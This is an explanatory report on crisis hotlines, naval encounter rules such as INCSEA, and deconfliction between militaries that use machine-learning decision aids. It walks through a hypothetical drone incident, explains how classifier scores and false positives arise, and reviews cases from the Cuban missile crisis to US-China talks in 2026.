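# Crisis Communication and Deconfliction Between Militaries That Use AI Decision Aids

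## What these channels are and what AI decision aids change

Crisis communication between militaries is the set of telephone links, agreed signals and liaison arrangements that rival armed forces maintain to keep an accident or misreading from starting a war. Deconfliction is the narrower task of keeping forces apart when they operate in the same area under different commands. The best-known arrangements date from the Cold War, when officers formed their picture of the other side from radar screens, intelligence reports and experience, and could usually give some account of how they had reached it. Armed forces now give part of that work to machine-learning software, which is fast but often produces results its users cannot explain. It is unclear whether the older arrangements still work under these conditions, and there is little evidence on the question.

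### An invented encounter

In a hypothetical case, two destroyers from rival states, A and B, are 40 kilometres apart in international waters. A surveillance drone from B's ship loses its control link and turns toward A's ship at 200 kilometres an hour, which will put it overhead in twelve minutes. Software on A's ship combines radar and camera data and changes the drone's label from "unknown" to "attack", with a score of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. A's captain turns the ship to bring more weapons to bear and switches on the radar that guides them. Similar software on B's ship classifies the turn and the radar signal as preparation to fire, with a score of 0.81. Neither captain wants a fight, and both have access to a telephone, but each has a screen that rates the other side as hostile.

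A channel's uses depend on who is at each end. The two crews can talk by radio under encounter rules, which set out agreed conduct and signals for ships and aircraft of different states that meet unexpectedly. The main examples are INCSEA, the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, and CUES, a naval code from 2014. If the rules include a signal for a vehicle out of control, B's watch officer can send it in seconds, without drafting a message or asking a superior, and A's watch officer already knows what it means.

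One level up, headquarters whose forces operate in the same area may have a deconfliction line, a working-level link that staff officers use to keep those forces apart. B's headquarters can pass on the drone's last known course, A's can say which way its ship will turn, and both can order their forces to keep a greater distance. They can do this without agreeing on who is to blame or what anyone intended.

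A hotline is a standing direct link between two governments or defence ministries for use in a crisis, like the one Washington and Moscow agreed on in 1963. Leaders and ministers use it to explain intent. B's defence minister could say that the drone has malfunctioned and that B is not attacking. If the message arrives before A has drawn its own conclusion, it is an incident notification. A has to do more in response to such a call than to a scripted signal or a request to move apart, because A has to change its assessment, meaning its current judgement of what B is doing or about to do.

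Suppose that every call fails. A shoots down the drone, B's captain takes the launch for the start of an attack, and B fires on A's ship. This is inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows because of a step that neither side intended, here a broken radio link. Ordinary caution can also lead to escalation, even without a malfunction. In *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Dennis Phua points out that a deployment meant to preserve flexibility may look like preparation for escalation, and extra surveillance may look like preparation for targeting. The turn that A's captain ordered is one such precaution.

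### Confidence-building measures and arms control

Hotlines and encounter rules are what diplomats call confidence-building measures, usually voluntary steps that make a state's actions easier to read and lower the risk of unintended conflict. Deconfliction lines serve the same purpose at a lower level. The term "confidence-building measures" entered diplomatic language through the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, in which 35 states agreed on voluntary exchange of information, notification and observation of major military activities, according to Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research.

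Arms control limits how many weapons a state may have, of what kind, or where, and usually includes some means of checking compliance. A confidence-building measure leaves arsenals as they are. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) treats the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to form in September 2026 as a confidence-building measure, because it has no enforcement or verification mechanism and would not restrain either country's AI. ABC News (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

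The boundary is not sharp. Puscas notes that the 1986 Stockholm Document contained confidence-building measures that states could verify, and that the 1990 Vienna Document provided for on-site inspections. The difference still matters for AI, because an unverified measure works only by changing what the other side believes. A telephone call achieves very little if nobody believes it, whereas scrapping a missile removes that missile even if neighbouring states distrust the government that scrapped it.

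### How a decision aid arrives at a score

An AI decision aid is software that uses machine learning to detect, classify or predict, or to recommend actions, while a commander makes the decision. The International Committee of the Red Cross likewise says in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* that decision support systems do not make the decision, though they often influence it significantly.

The system would produce the drone's 0.87 roughly as follows. Radar returns and camera images arrive many times a second, and one model picks out whatever is probably an object rather than waves or clutter. Tracking software joins successive detections into a track with a position, speed and heading. Another model compares features of that track, such as its size, height, speed and point of origin, with patterns learned from past examples. It gives each possible label a score, in this case 0.87 for "attack",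 0.09 for "surveillance" and 0.04 for "civilian". When the score for a dangerous label crosses a threshold set by the designers or crew, the system displays an alert. Some systems then rank the threats and propose a response.

Navies already have or are buying most of these parts. Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (October 2026) reported a US Navy production contract for software that uses shipboard cameras and infrared sensors to detect, track and classify vessels. The software shows the vessels' predicted movements in the combat information center and raises alerts for those on potentially dangerous trajectories. It supports awareness and safe navigation but does not judge whether a vessel is hostile. The Royal Navy went further in a 2021 trial against live missiles off Scotland and Norway. Startle, one of the two programs tested, gave operators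 alerts and recommendations about the air picture. The Royal Navy's *Navy tests artificial intelligence against supersonic missiles* (2021) reported that the other, Sycoiea, evaluated threats and advised on the best weapon faster than the most experienced operator could. This is the navy's own account, and it gives no error rates.

Headquarters use larger systems of the same general type. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes software that takes in sensor reports, imagery, intelligence, weather and social media. The software keeps a continuously updated store of knowledge and uses it to generate different information for each user. An air defender gets a list of airborne objects that might pose a threat and the friendly units available to intercept them. A senior regional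 commander gets unusual patterns in an adversary's behaviour, an estimate of the risk, and suggestions for reducing it or deterring the adversary. The commander's version matters more for hotlines because it is closer to what a minister would have during a call.

A false positive is a warning of a threat that does not exist. Even a good classifier produces many of them when real threats are rare. In a hypothetical case where one contact in a thousand is an attacker, a system might flag 99% of attackers and 2% of harmless contacts. Out of 10,000 contacts, it would flag practically all of the 10 attackers and about 200 of the 9,990 harmless contacts, so only about one in twenty alerts would be real. Raising the alert threshold reduces false positives, but more attackers go undetected, so a crew that expects missiles will be reluctant to raise it.

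A's captain also can't take the 0.87 at face value as a probability. It reflects the training examples and may mean little where conditions differ from them. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* lists this kind of shift among the main limits of decision aids, along with the scarcity of combat data. It also separates predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. Software can use physical laws to predict well where the drone will be in three minutes. Whether B means to attack is a question about people, and some of the uncertainty will remain however good the sensors are. A captain who sees only a single number on a screen may not be able to tell which kind of prediction it is. The shortage of examples is worst in nuclear early warning. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* observes that there is no large set of real nuclear attacks to learn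 from, so developers would have to train on simulated data.

A system is opaque if its users cannot tell, in the time available, why it gave a particular output. Older military software often followed if/then rules, and an officer could in principle find the rule behind an output. A trained model's output instead comes from a very large number of numerical settings acting together. Engineers with a few weeks may be able to work out what drove a score, but a watch officer with a few minutes generally can't. Combining sources makes an output even harder to explain. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes a planned US system that would fuse live video, satellite imagery, radar and classified intelligence reports into one picture of missile threats. If that picture is wrong, the fault could lie in any of the feeds or in the way the software joined them.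 Asking a language model for its reasons is not a dependable solution because, as CSET warns, such models can fabricate justifications.

### Time

The first difficulty for crisis channels is that a machine-supported decision may come before a call connects. Decision time, the interval between a warning and the last moment when a response can still be chosen, can be much shorter than the time a weapon takes to arrive. In early 2024 the captain of the destroyer USS Mason, then under attack from the Houthi militia in Yemen, told CBS that the crew could see an anti-ship ballistic missile one to two minutes out and that this left 9 to 15 seconds to decide what to do (Rev, *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*). In those seconds, crews often have to choose a weapon as well as decide whether to fire, according to CBS News' article *U.S. Navy three-star admiral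 discusses the mission...*.

No hotline can help in 9 seconds, with or without AI. In slower cases, such as the invented drone with its twelve minutes or an unexplained troop movement that plays out over a day, decision aids can either help or hinder communication. If software identifies the drone at 40 kilometres when a human operator would have done so at 15, A's captain has twelve minutes instead of four and a half, and a call to B becomes more practical. That gain disappears if the captain acts as soon as the alert appears, which he or she may be tempted to do. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes the attraction of operating at "machine speed", where a force that completes its decisions first can get ahead of its opponent. A captain who suspects that B's software is just as quick has less reason to wait.

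*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) states that much of past crisis management relied on bilateral channels and on having hours rather than seconds to decide. It rates a decline in the capacity to de-escalate as "somewhat likely", but allows that AI tools for early warning and communication could offset or even reverse the decline if they arrive in time. Phua's argument is narrower and easier to accept than this forecast. Software can flag an anomaly and generate options in seconds, but leaders still have to weigh competing explanations, consult allies and judge how their own moves will look. Because most of this interpretation doesn't speed up along with the warning, leaders face pressure to do something visible while they are still unsure what the event means.

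### Content

The second difficulty remains even when the call connects in time. Suppose B's headquarters reaches A's and asks why A's ship has switched on its weapons radar. A's duty officer can say that the drone is approaching and give its speed and heading, but may be unable to say why the software rated this drone as an attack when it had rated a similar one as surveillance the day before. B then has nothing specific to correct. If A had said that the drone was flying without its usual identification signal, B could have explained that the signal failed along with the control link.

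The listener has the same problem. B says that the drone has lost its link. The screen on A's ship still shows 0.87, because a telephone call is not one of the software's inputs, and A's officers must decide how far B's statement should lower a number whose origin they don't understand. They may defer to the screen, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. They also know that B would say the same thing if the attack were real. According to another CSET study, commanders turn to AI to reduce their uncertainty about an adversary's intentions, but relying on it adds uncertainty about whether the system has failed.

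*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites the analyst Meserole's view that an accident with a military AI system would be exceedingly difficult to de-escalate if another state had interpreted it as aggression. The paper concludes that states should agree on communication protocols suited to AI before they deploy autonomous weapons. This argument is about what could happen, and the opacity of AI is partly an old problem made worse. Human analysts cannot always explain their hunches either, and governments have long refused to tell rivals how they know what they know. Decision aids may even reduce the problem. The system that Naval Today describes generates machine-readable records of surface contacts, which reduces the reliance on handwritten logs. A headquarters with such a record could check within minutes where and when a drone turned, though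 it might not share the record with a rival.

### Why the kind of evidence matters

No government is publicly known to have used, or tried to use, a hotline to correct another government's AI assessment. Secrecy may partly explain this, since governments rarely publish what they said on such calls and have little reason to disclose what software their officers were using. But the technology is also new in this role. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* says of the wider debate that the evidence for an empirical assessment is lacking, because it is too early in the integration of AI into the nuclear domain.

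The available evidence is therefore indirect, and what it can support varies considerably. The history of hotlines, encounter rules and deconfliction lines comes from real confrontations, but mostly between people who formed their assessments without machine learning. It also includes failures that software did not cause. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Securing the Signal* mentions China's refusal to respond after the 2023 balloon incident with the United States, and it lists the use of channels for coercion and technical sabotage among the ways they break down. An unanswered call in a future crisis would therefore not by itself be evidence that AI was at fault.

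Case reports of false alarms and mistaken shootdowns show how operators responded to wrong machine outputs when lives were at stake, but the best-known system in these reports, the Soviet satellite warning network that failed in 1983, did not use machine learning. Observations of AI in service cover the right technology, but much of this evidence comes from the armed forces and companies that run the systems, and it deals more with finding targets than with reassuring a rival. Theory can show when a message ought to change a listener's mind, if its assumptions hold. Experiments and simulations allow controlled comparisons, but nobody in them risks a war. The texts of proposals and agreements record what governments have discussed or promised, but a promise to set up a communication line is weak evidence that anyone will answer it.

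## Hotlines: how they work and how they were used in crises

Washington and Moscow set up the first hotline in 1963 because messages between them had been too slow during the Cuban missile crisis, which, as The Watch recounts, had taken them to the brink of nuclear war. They had no direct link during the crisis. On 26 October 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent President John F. Kennedy a long letter that hinted at a settlement. The US embassy in Moscow received it at 4:43 p.m. (9:43 a.m. in Washington). Embassy staff translated and encoded it, then cabled it in sections. The last section reached the State Department at about 9 p.m. Washington time, more than eleven hours after the letter had arrived at the embassy. The next morning, before Kennedy had answered, Radio Moscow broadcast a second letter with stiffer terms.

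Messages from the Soviet embassy in Washington were no quicker. Anatoly Dobrynin, the ambassador, later recalled handing his coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle. When Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, he had the message read out on the radio because that was faster than diplomatic channels. The delays also confused Kennedy's advisers, who had two letters in front of them and could not tell which one reflected Khrushchev's current position, or whether he was still in charge.

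### The Moscow-Washington line

The 1963 link connected the Pentagon and Moscow by teleprinter, a machine that sends and prints typed messages. It had no voice circuit, although films usually show a red telephone. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a reserve.

Both governments had reasons to prefer text. On a call, leaders without a common language would have needed interpreters working at speed, and an interpreter's mistake or an angry tone could have done irreversible damage. Leaders can discuss a written message with advisers before answering it, and both sides have the same record of the exchange. But they can't ask a quick question and hear how the other reacts.

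The Americans wrote in English and the Soviets in Russian, so the two governments exchanged teleprinters to let each end print both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. The receiving side translated each message, which kept the sender's own words as the authoritative version and let the recipient's specialists look for shades of meaning in the original. Operators encrypted each message by combining it with a tape of random characters that they used only once. This method is secure and did not require either side to reveal its better cipher machines to the other.

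Operators tested the link every hour, sending passages of literature among other things. The cable was vulnerable to accidents. A Danish bulldozer operator cut it near Copenhagen, and a Finnish farmer once ploughed it up. The two governments agreed in 1971 to add satellite circuits, which came into service in 1978. They added fax in the mid-1980s so that leaders could send maps and drawings, and in 2008 they moved to a computer link that carries email and has a chat function for the operators. Transmission is now practically instant, so the remaining delay comes from drafting, translating and deciding, which the upgrades have done little to shorten.

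### Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

A line kept for emergencies carries little except test messages, whereas the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers exchange routine notices about missiles and arms control. In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the centers, which opened the following April, one in the State Department and the other in the Soviet defence ministry. Duty officers staff them day and night. Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that the director of the American center is a State Department official and the deputy is a senior officer on active duty, traditionally from the Air Force.

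Most of the traffic follows fixed formats. A 1988 agreement, for instance, requires at least 24 hours' notice before a test launch of a long-range ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. The duty officer fills in the standard fields, and the officer at the other end doesn't have to interpret prose. Under New START, the 2010 treaty on strategic arms, the two sides had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023, when Russia suspended its participation.

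Such messages are valuable largely because they are routine. Officers on both sides practise with the equipment every day. Each government can also compare the notices with what its own radars and satellites then observe, and over the years this shows whether the other side's notices are accurate, a record that doesn't exist for an unexpected call from a minister.

The format may also matter for AI decision aids. Unlike a telephone call, a message with fixed fields for position, time and vehicle type could feed into the software, which would then need a rule for how far to trust a rival's data. The centers' record only modestly supports this idea, because most of their notices concern events that the sender has planned and has no strong reason to lie about.

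### Two Middle East wars

The line had its first serious test on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, sent a message that morning calling for an immediate end to the fighting. It arrived at the Pentagon, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, later recalled his surprise that the line did not reach the White House. Technicians had to connect it while Kosygin waited. President Lyndon Johnson replied that he too would work for a ceasefire. The two men exchanged about twenty messages over the six days of the war, and the State Department has since published them.

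One of these did roughly what an incident notification would have to do in a crisis involving AI. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship off the Sinai coast. US Sixth Fleet carriers launched aircraft toward the scene, and so toward Egypt, a Soviet partner at war. Soviet ships were watching the fleet and could easily have read the launch as American entry into the fighting. Johnson wrote to Kosygin that Israel had apparently hit the ship in error and that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Kosygin answered within about an hour that he had passed the message to the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. The message gave an observable fact (aircraft were flying), a reason, and a limit on what the aircraft would do, which the Soviets could check by watching where the planes went.

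Two days later, with Israeli troops advancing in Syria, Kosygin used the same line to warn that unless they stopped within hours, the Soviet Union would take the steps it thought necessary, including military ones. Llewellyn Thompson, then the US ambassador to Moscow, checked the Russian text and confirmed that it mentioned military action. Johnson replied that Israel had promised to stop, and ordered the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The fighting ended that day. It is hard to credit the hotline alone, since Washington was also pressing Israel and the fleet movement was itself a signal. But the message let Johnson see exactly what Kosygin was threatening and under what condition, which he could not have learned from watching Soviet forces.

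The hotline was less effective in the 1973 war. On 23 October Leonid Brezhnev, then the Soviet leader, used it to complain that Israel was breaking a ceasefire that the two powers had arranged. President Richard Nixon replied that the United States accepted responsibility for getting Israel to stop, but the fighting continued. The most dangerous message of the war came the following evening, when Dobrynin read it to Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, over an ordinary telephone rather than sending it by hotline. In it, Brezhnev proposed that both powers send troops to enforce the ceasefire and wrote that otherwise he might have to consider acting alone.

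Kissinger and other senior officials met through the night, largely without Nixon. They also had intelligence that Soviet airborne divisions were on alert. Before midnight they raised the alert level of US forces worldwide, but they did not send their written reply to the Soviet embassy until toward dawn. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended the Kremlin's meetings, later wrote that the leadership had not expected the alert and was puzzled by it. Brezhnev chose not to order an alert in response, and the crisis eased the next day. The hotline had existed for ten years, and both sides had used it the day before. But the Americans signaled with their forces first and explained afterwards, because they wanted to deter Moscow and reassurance would have worked against that.

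### The India-Pakistan call of May 2025

India and Pakistan have a telephone line between their directors general of military operations, the generals who run operations at each army's headquarters and can give orders. The two offices use it routinely, often every week, to deal with firing and other incidents along the disputed border in Kashmir.

In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir and India struck targets in Pakistan in response. By India's account, its director general of military operations, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, tried to contact his Pakistani counterpart after the first strikes on 7 May to explain them, and the Pakistani side rebuffed him. Both countries then widened their attacks to air bases. At 3:35 p.m. Indian time on 10 May, the Pakistani director, Major General Kashif Abdullah, called Ghai. They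 agreed to stop all firing and military action on land, in the air and at sea from 5 p.m.

The call set when the fighting would stop and what the ceasefire would cover, which two armies need to agree on to stop together. Each accused the other of violations that night, but the ceasefire held, and in a second call on 12 May the directors agreed to consider reducing troops near the border. Accounts differ on how much the first call did to bring about the ceasefire. President Donald Trump announced it before either government did and credited American mediation, while India insisted that the two armies had arranged it directly. Both accounts could be partly right, since politicians may have decided to stop after talking to Washington and then left the generals to work out how.

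Between 7 and 10 May 2025, the Indian and Pakistani governments became willing to stop fighting, while the hotline between them stayed the same. An open line had also been of little help in March 2022, when India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan. But in 2025 the officers who had to carry out the ceasefire already had each other's number and were used to talking, so they could settle terms within an hour and a half of its start.

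### Calls that China did not take

The best-documented failures are between the United States and China. Karson and Koh report that American calls to Beijing went unanswered after two deadly accidents. In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Washington called the bombing a targeting mistake, and President Bill Clinton did not speak to Chinese President Jiang Zemin until a week later. In April 2001, a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing on the island, where China held its 24 crew members for eleven days. Diplomats ended the standoff with a carefully worded American letter of regret.

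In both cases, top leaders had no contact in the first hours, when an incident notification is most useful. Neither case led to further military action, but the damage to the embassy and the aircraft was already done, and neither side had forces about to fire on the other. A similar delay would be more dangerous while a drone was still approaching a ship.

The two defence ministries opened a dedicated line, the Defense Telephone Link, in 2008. According to Karson and Koh, a call requires 48 hours' notice, whereas A's captain had twelve minutes in the invented encounter. A link with this rule can help ministers arrange a conversation in a crisis that builds over days, but it would be useless for explaining a malfunction while it is happening.

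Even in slower crises the link has not worked. It went unused in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and again in early 2023, when a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States and an American fighter shot it down. China did not formally suspend the link in either case, but in 2022 it cut many other defence contacts. South China Morning Post's *Xi-Biden talks help restore US-China defence dialogues* (2023) lists calls between theatre commanders, the officers in charge of forces in a region, and meetings on defence policy and maritime safety. In 2023 the Pentagon said it had asked for a call between the defence chiefs just after shooting the balloon down, and that China had refused. China's defence ministry confirmed the refusal and said the American use of force had not created the right atmosphere for talks.

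Contacts resumed after US President Joe Biden and Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in November 2023. Their agreement included a channel between the head of the US Indo-Pacific Command and the Chinese commanders responsible for operations near Taiwan, Japan and the South China Sea, according to Teng and Abbugao (2024). In May 2024 the two countries' defence chiefs met for the first time in 18 months and, as Semafor reported, confirmed a plan for a working group on crisis communication. In November 2024 Chinese defence minister Dong Jun declined to meet his American counterpart in Laos, citing US arms sales to Taiwan.

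There is less evidence about China's other defence hotline, which it opened with Japan in 2023. Japan says that on 6 December 2025, Chinese carrier-based fighters aimed their radar at Japanese fighters near Okinawa, which pilots can take as preparation to fire. Tokyo summoned the Chinese ambassador, and the two governments argued in public over who had behaved dangerously. The public protest doesn't show whether officials also tried the hotline or whether anyone answered, so the incident can't count as either a success or a failure of the hotline.

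### The US-China memorandum of 2026

The United States and China have spent the past year trying to set up a more reliable arrangement. AP's *US and China agree to set up direct military communication channels* reported that Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, announced the channels in November 2025 after talks with Dong in Malaysia. Business Recorder's *US seeks to reboot military channels with China after Trump-Xi meet* noted that such channels had already existed for years and had at times fallen out of use. The Chinese summary of the meeting quoted Dong on policy dialogue that would build trust.

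Lower-level talks continued through the winter and spring. In December 2025 an American official told a Chinese general in Washington that the United States wanted a wider range of military contacts, according to *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* from the U.S. Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). Officers held another round of maritime safety talks in Hawaii in 2026. Yet Dong skipped the Shangri-La Dialogue, the main annual gathering of Asian defence officials, for the second year in a row, according to South China Morning Post's *US and China hold ‘candid’ maritime military safety talks in Hawaii* (2026).

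The firmest promise came from Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, when the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The Chinese foreign ministry's one-page statement on the summit also covered the AI incident channel. ABC News described the statement as light on details.

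The crisis communication working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The American side sent Cynthia Carras, who is responsible for China policy in the Department of War, and the Chinese side sent Wang Wei, a senior colonel in the office that handles the People's Liberation Army's foreign contacts. According to the department's summary, relayed in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), they discussed additional channels and how to communicate quickly. In a statement carried by Global Times (2026), China's defence ministry called it the group's fourth meeting and spoke of avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation. Neither summary mentions the memorandum, which both governments had promised only five weeks earlier.

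*США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026), an article in the Russian magazine *Profil*, relayed a South China Morning Post report that disagreements inside the US administration were slowing negotiations. The report relied on unnamed sources, so it deserves some caution. If it is right, Washington was reluctant as well as Beijing.

The negotiators were reportedly aiming for Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, but no signature was announced. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions an action plan for the overall relationship, which the two sides still have to write. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described the results on American television the day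 after the meeting and emphasized an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. He did not mention the memorandum either. As of early December 2026, it still appears to be unsigned. Trump and Xi are due to meet again mid-month at the G20 summit in Miami.

A signature would reveal little without the terms. It would be useful to know how much notice a call needs, which officers may place one without asking their leaders, and whether the line stays open when the politicians have stopped speaking. The last is the hardest to write into a memorandum, since a government that wants to show anger can always refuse to answer.

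### Why a government might not answer

American officials tend to read Chinese silence as a political signal. Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, calls closing military channels a longtime tactic for expressing frustration with the United States. A senior US defence official told reporters that China's stated reason, arms sales to Taiwan, was probably not sincere, and listed the earlier reasons as sanctions, the balloon and Pelosi's visit. A 2021 dispute over protocol fits the same pattern. Lloyd Austin, then US defence secretary, asked to speak to a senior general instead of the defence minister, and Chinese media accused him of ignoring protocol. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2021) noted that the two governments had settled such disputes elsewhere, and concluded that bad relations were the real obstacle.

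Some of the evidence supports this reading fairly well. In November 2024, when Dong refused to meet Austin, the working-level talks on maritime safety went ahead as planned, according to Nghiên cứu Biển Đông, a Vietnamese site on the South China Sea. A government that wanted to show displeasure without giving up much would cancel the visible meeting and keep the useful one. In 2022, however, China cancelled the maritime talks too.

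Another explanation is that nobody on the Chinese side may be able to answer in the first hours. Major decisions belong to a small group of party leaders and to the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces, and an officer who spoke before they had agreed on a position would be taking a personal risk. Robertson describes the post of defence minister as largely ceremonial. If so, a minister who takes the call can neither explain what the forces are doing nor order them to stop. This explanation fits 1999 and 2001, when China was silent at first but began talks within days. It can't explain why China kept some channels shut for more than a year after August 2022, because its leaders had ample time to agree on a position.

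Western analysts also often attribute to Beijing the argument that a reliable hotline would make things worse. US ships and aircraft operate close to China's coast, and if their commanders know that a call will sort out any accident, they may come closer and more often. On this view, uncertainty about whether anyone will answer is a deterrent. Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, made a related point at the Shangri-La Dialogue in June 2023, when he said the best way to avoid incidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from other countries' territory. China-US Focus traces the disagreement to the two countries' priorities, with the US emphasising managing crises, China emphasising preventing them, and each blaming the other for the tension. The Express Tribune reported that US officials and analysts saw a troubling gap between how the two countries viewed military risk.

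The evidence for this last explanation comes mostly from what officials say about American patrols, and little of it shows how they decided to leave a particular call unanswered. China has also agreed to many channels over the years, which would be odd if it thought them harmful in themselves. It may want them for calm periods and for accidents it considers nobody's fault, but withhold them when it thinks the other side caused the trouble.

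The explanations can all be true at once, but they call for different remedies. If silence is a signal, better equipment will not help, and a low-profile link between working officers is more likely to survive a quarrel than one between ministers. Karson and Koh similarly recommend that civilian agencies host channels for AI incidents, because military contacts are especially vulnerable to political shocks. If replies are slow because leaders decide collectively, they could approve certain messages in advance, such as a bare report of a malfunction that an officer may send or acknowledge without taking a position. AI decision aids do the most harm in this case, because they shorten the time before one side acts while the other side's committee remains as slow as before. If Beijing believes that channels reward risky patrols, it will want limits on the patrols in return for answering.

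### Limits of the record

Past crises in which leaders used hotlines are a poor guide to whether hotlines work, because leaders choose when to call. None of those between nuclear powers ended in nuclear war, but leaders may be more likely to call when they already want a way out. Suppose both leaders want a way out in ten of twenty crises, and those ten end peacefully while the other ten end in fighting, whatever anyone says on the line. If leaders use the line in eight of the first ten and two of the others, then eight of the ten crises with a call end in peace, against two of the ten without one, even though the calls changed nothing. The crisis between India and Pakistan in May 2025 may partly fit this pattern.

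The bias can also make a helpful hotline seem to do nothing. If leaders keep the line for the worst moments, the crises with calls will be more dangerous than average. There are too few cases to correct reliably for bias in either direction.

Publicity also distorts the count. A government whose call goes unanswered has a reason to tell reporters, as the Pentagon did in 2023. Governments that clear up a misunderstanding by phone have a reason to keep quiet, particularly if one of them made an embarrassing mistake. The published record therefore probably overrepresents failures like those between the US and China relative to small successes.

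Studying single cases closely reveals somewhat more than counting cases. In the case of the Liberty message, we know that the aircraft took off, Johnson explained why, and Kosygin passed the explanation to Cairo. But the surviving documents do not show how Soviet commanders would have interpreted those aircraft without the message.

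## Rules for encounters at sea and in the air

In June 1967, Johnson told Kosygin why American carrier aircraft had taken off. Encounter rules let crews exchange that sort of information directly, without going through a capital. Most are modelled on INCSEA, which the American and Soviet navies negotiated after a decade of collisions, low passes and mock attacks. In May 1968 a Soviet Tu-16 bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making close passes of the carrier USS Essex, killing everyone aboard the bomber. Washington had proposed talks that spring, and Moscow accepted in November 1970. According to Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs wrote the text in only two nine-day sessions and kept the talks away from political attention. US Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

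### INCSEA clause by clause

Under Article II, both navies must follow the same collision regulations as merchant ships. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) sets out the provisions of Article III, which covers conduct that is rare between merchant ships. Warships near each other must stay well clear. They may not hinder the other side's formation (a group of ships manoeuvring together) or get in the way of a carrier launching or landing aircraft, which has to hold a steady course. A ship may shadow the other side's ships, which both navies intended to keep doing, but it must keep a safe distance and not embarrass or endanger them.

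The clause that matters most for AI decision aids bans simulated attacks. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) summarises it as a ban on aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. Crews also may not launch objects toward a passing ship or light up its bridge, which at night can blind the officer in charge. Under Article IV, pilots may not practise attacks on the other side's ships or aircraft, perform aerobatics over its ships or drop hazardous objects near them. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships.

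Ships in sight of one another announce what they are doing with signals from the collision regulations and the International Code of Signals, a set of flag, light and radio codes that seafarers everywhere use. The American and Soviet navies added their own list of signals in the agreement's first year. For example, IR1 means that a ship is engaged in oceanographic operations. A Soviet signalman could send that code and an American could look it up without either knowing the other's language.

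Under the remaining clauses, a navy planning something dangerous to ships or aircraft should normally announce it three to five days ahead, according to the Federation of American Scientists. After an incident, the US Navy gives its information to Moscow's naval attaché in Washington, and Moscow's navy gives its information to the American attaché in Moscow. Delegations meet every year to review what has happened. Moscow later signed similar agreements with eleven other NATO members, from Britain in 1986 to Turkey in 2004, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

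### Why it worked without inspectors or fixed distances

INCSEA has no inspections and hardly needs them, because the people affected by a breach witness it. A destroyer's crew can see and photograph a jet that flies over its deck. Crews could also apply the rules from the first day, because the rules required no new equipment and relied on seamanship that both navies already taught.

The Soviet Union wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft. The United States refused, and the Soviets gave way after being promised that the question could be reopened later, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea*. The two sides never settled it. Loose wording such as "well clear" has an advantage at sea, because a distance that is safe between two slow frigates isn't safe for a jet. A published minimum can also encourage crews to go right up to it.

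This leaves encounters open to misinterpretation. In February 2017 a Russian Su-24 attack aircraft passed within about 180 metres of the destroyer USS Porter in the Black Sea, flying at a height of 90 metres and at more than 900 kilometres an hour. A captain in that position has to judge whether the pass is rude or hostile, and American rules of engagement require commanders to defend their ships against demonstrated hostile intent. In 2016 the Russian admiral Vladimir Komoyedov complained that the agreement still specified no distances. The U.S. Naval Institute article partly supports this view, since radar and GPS now make distances easy to measure and cameras make breaches easy to document.

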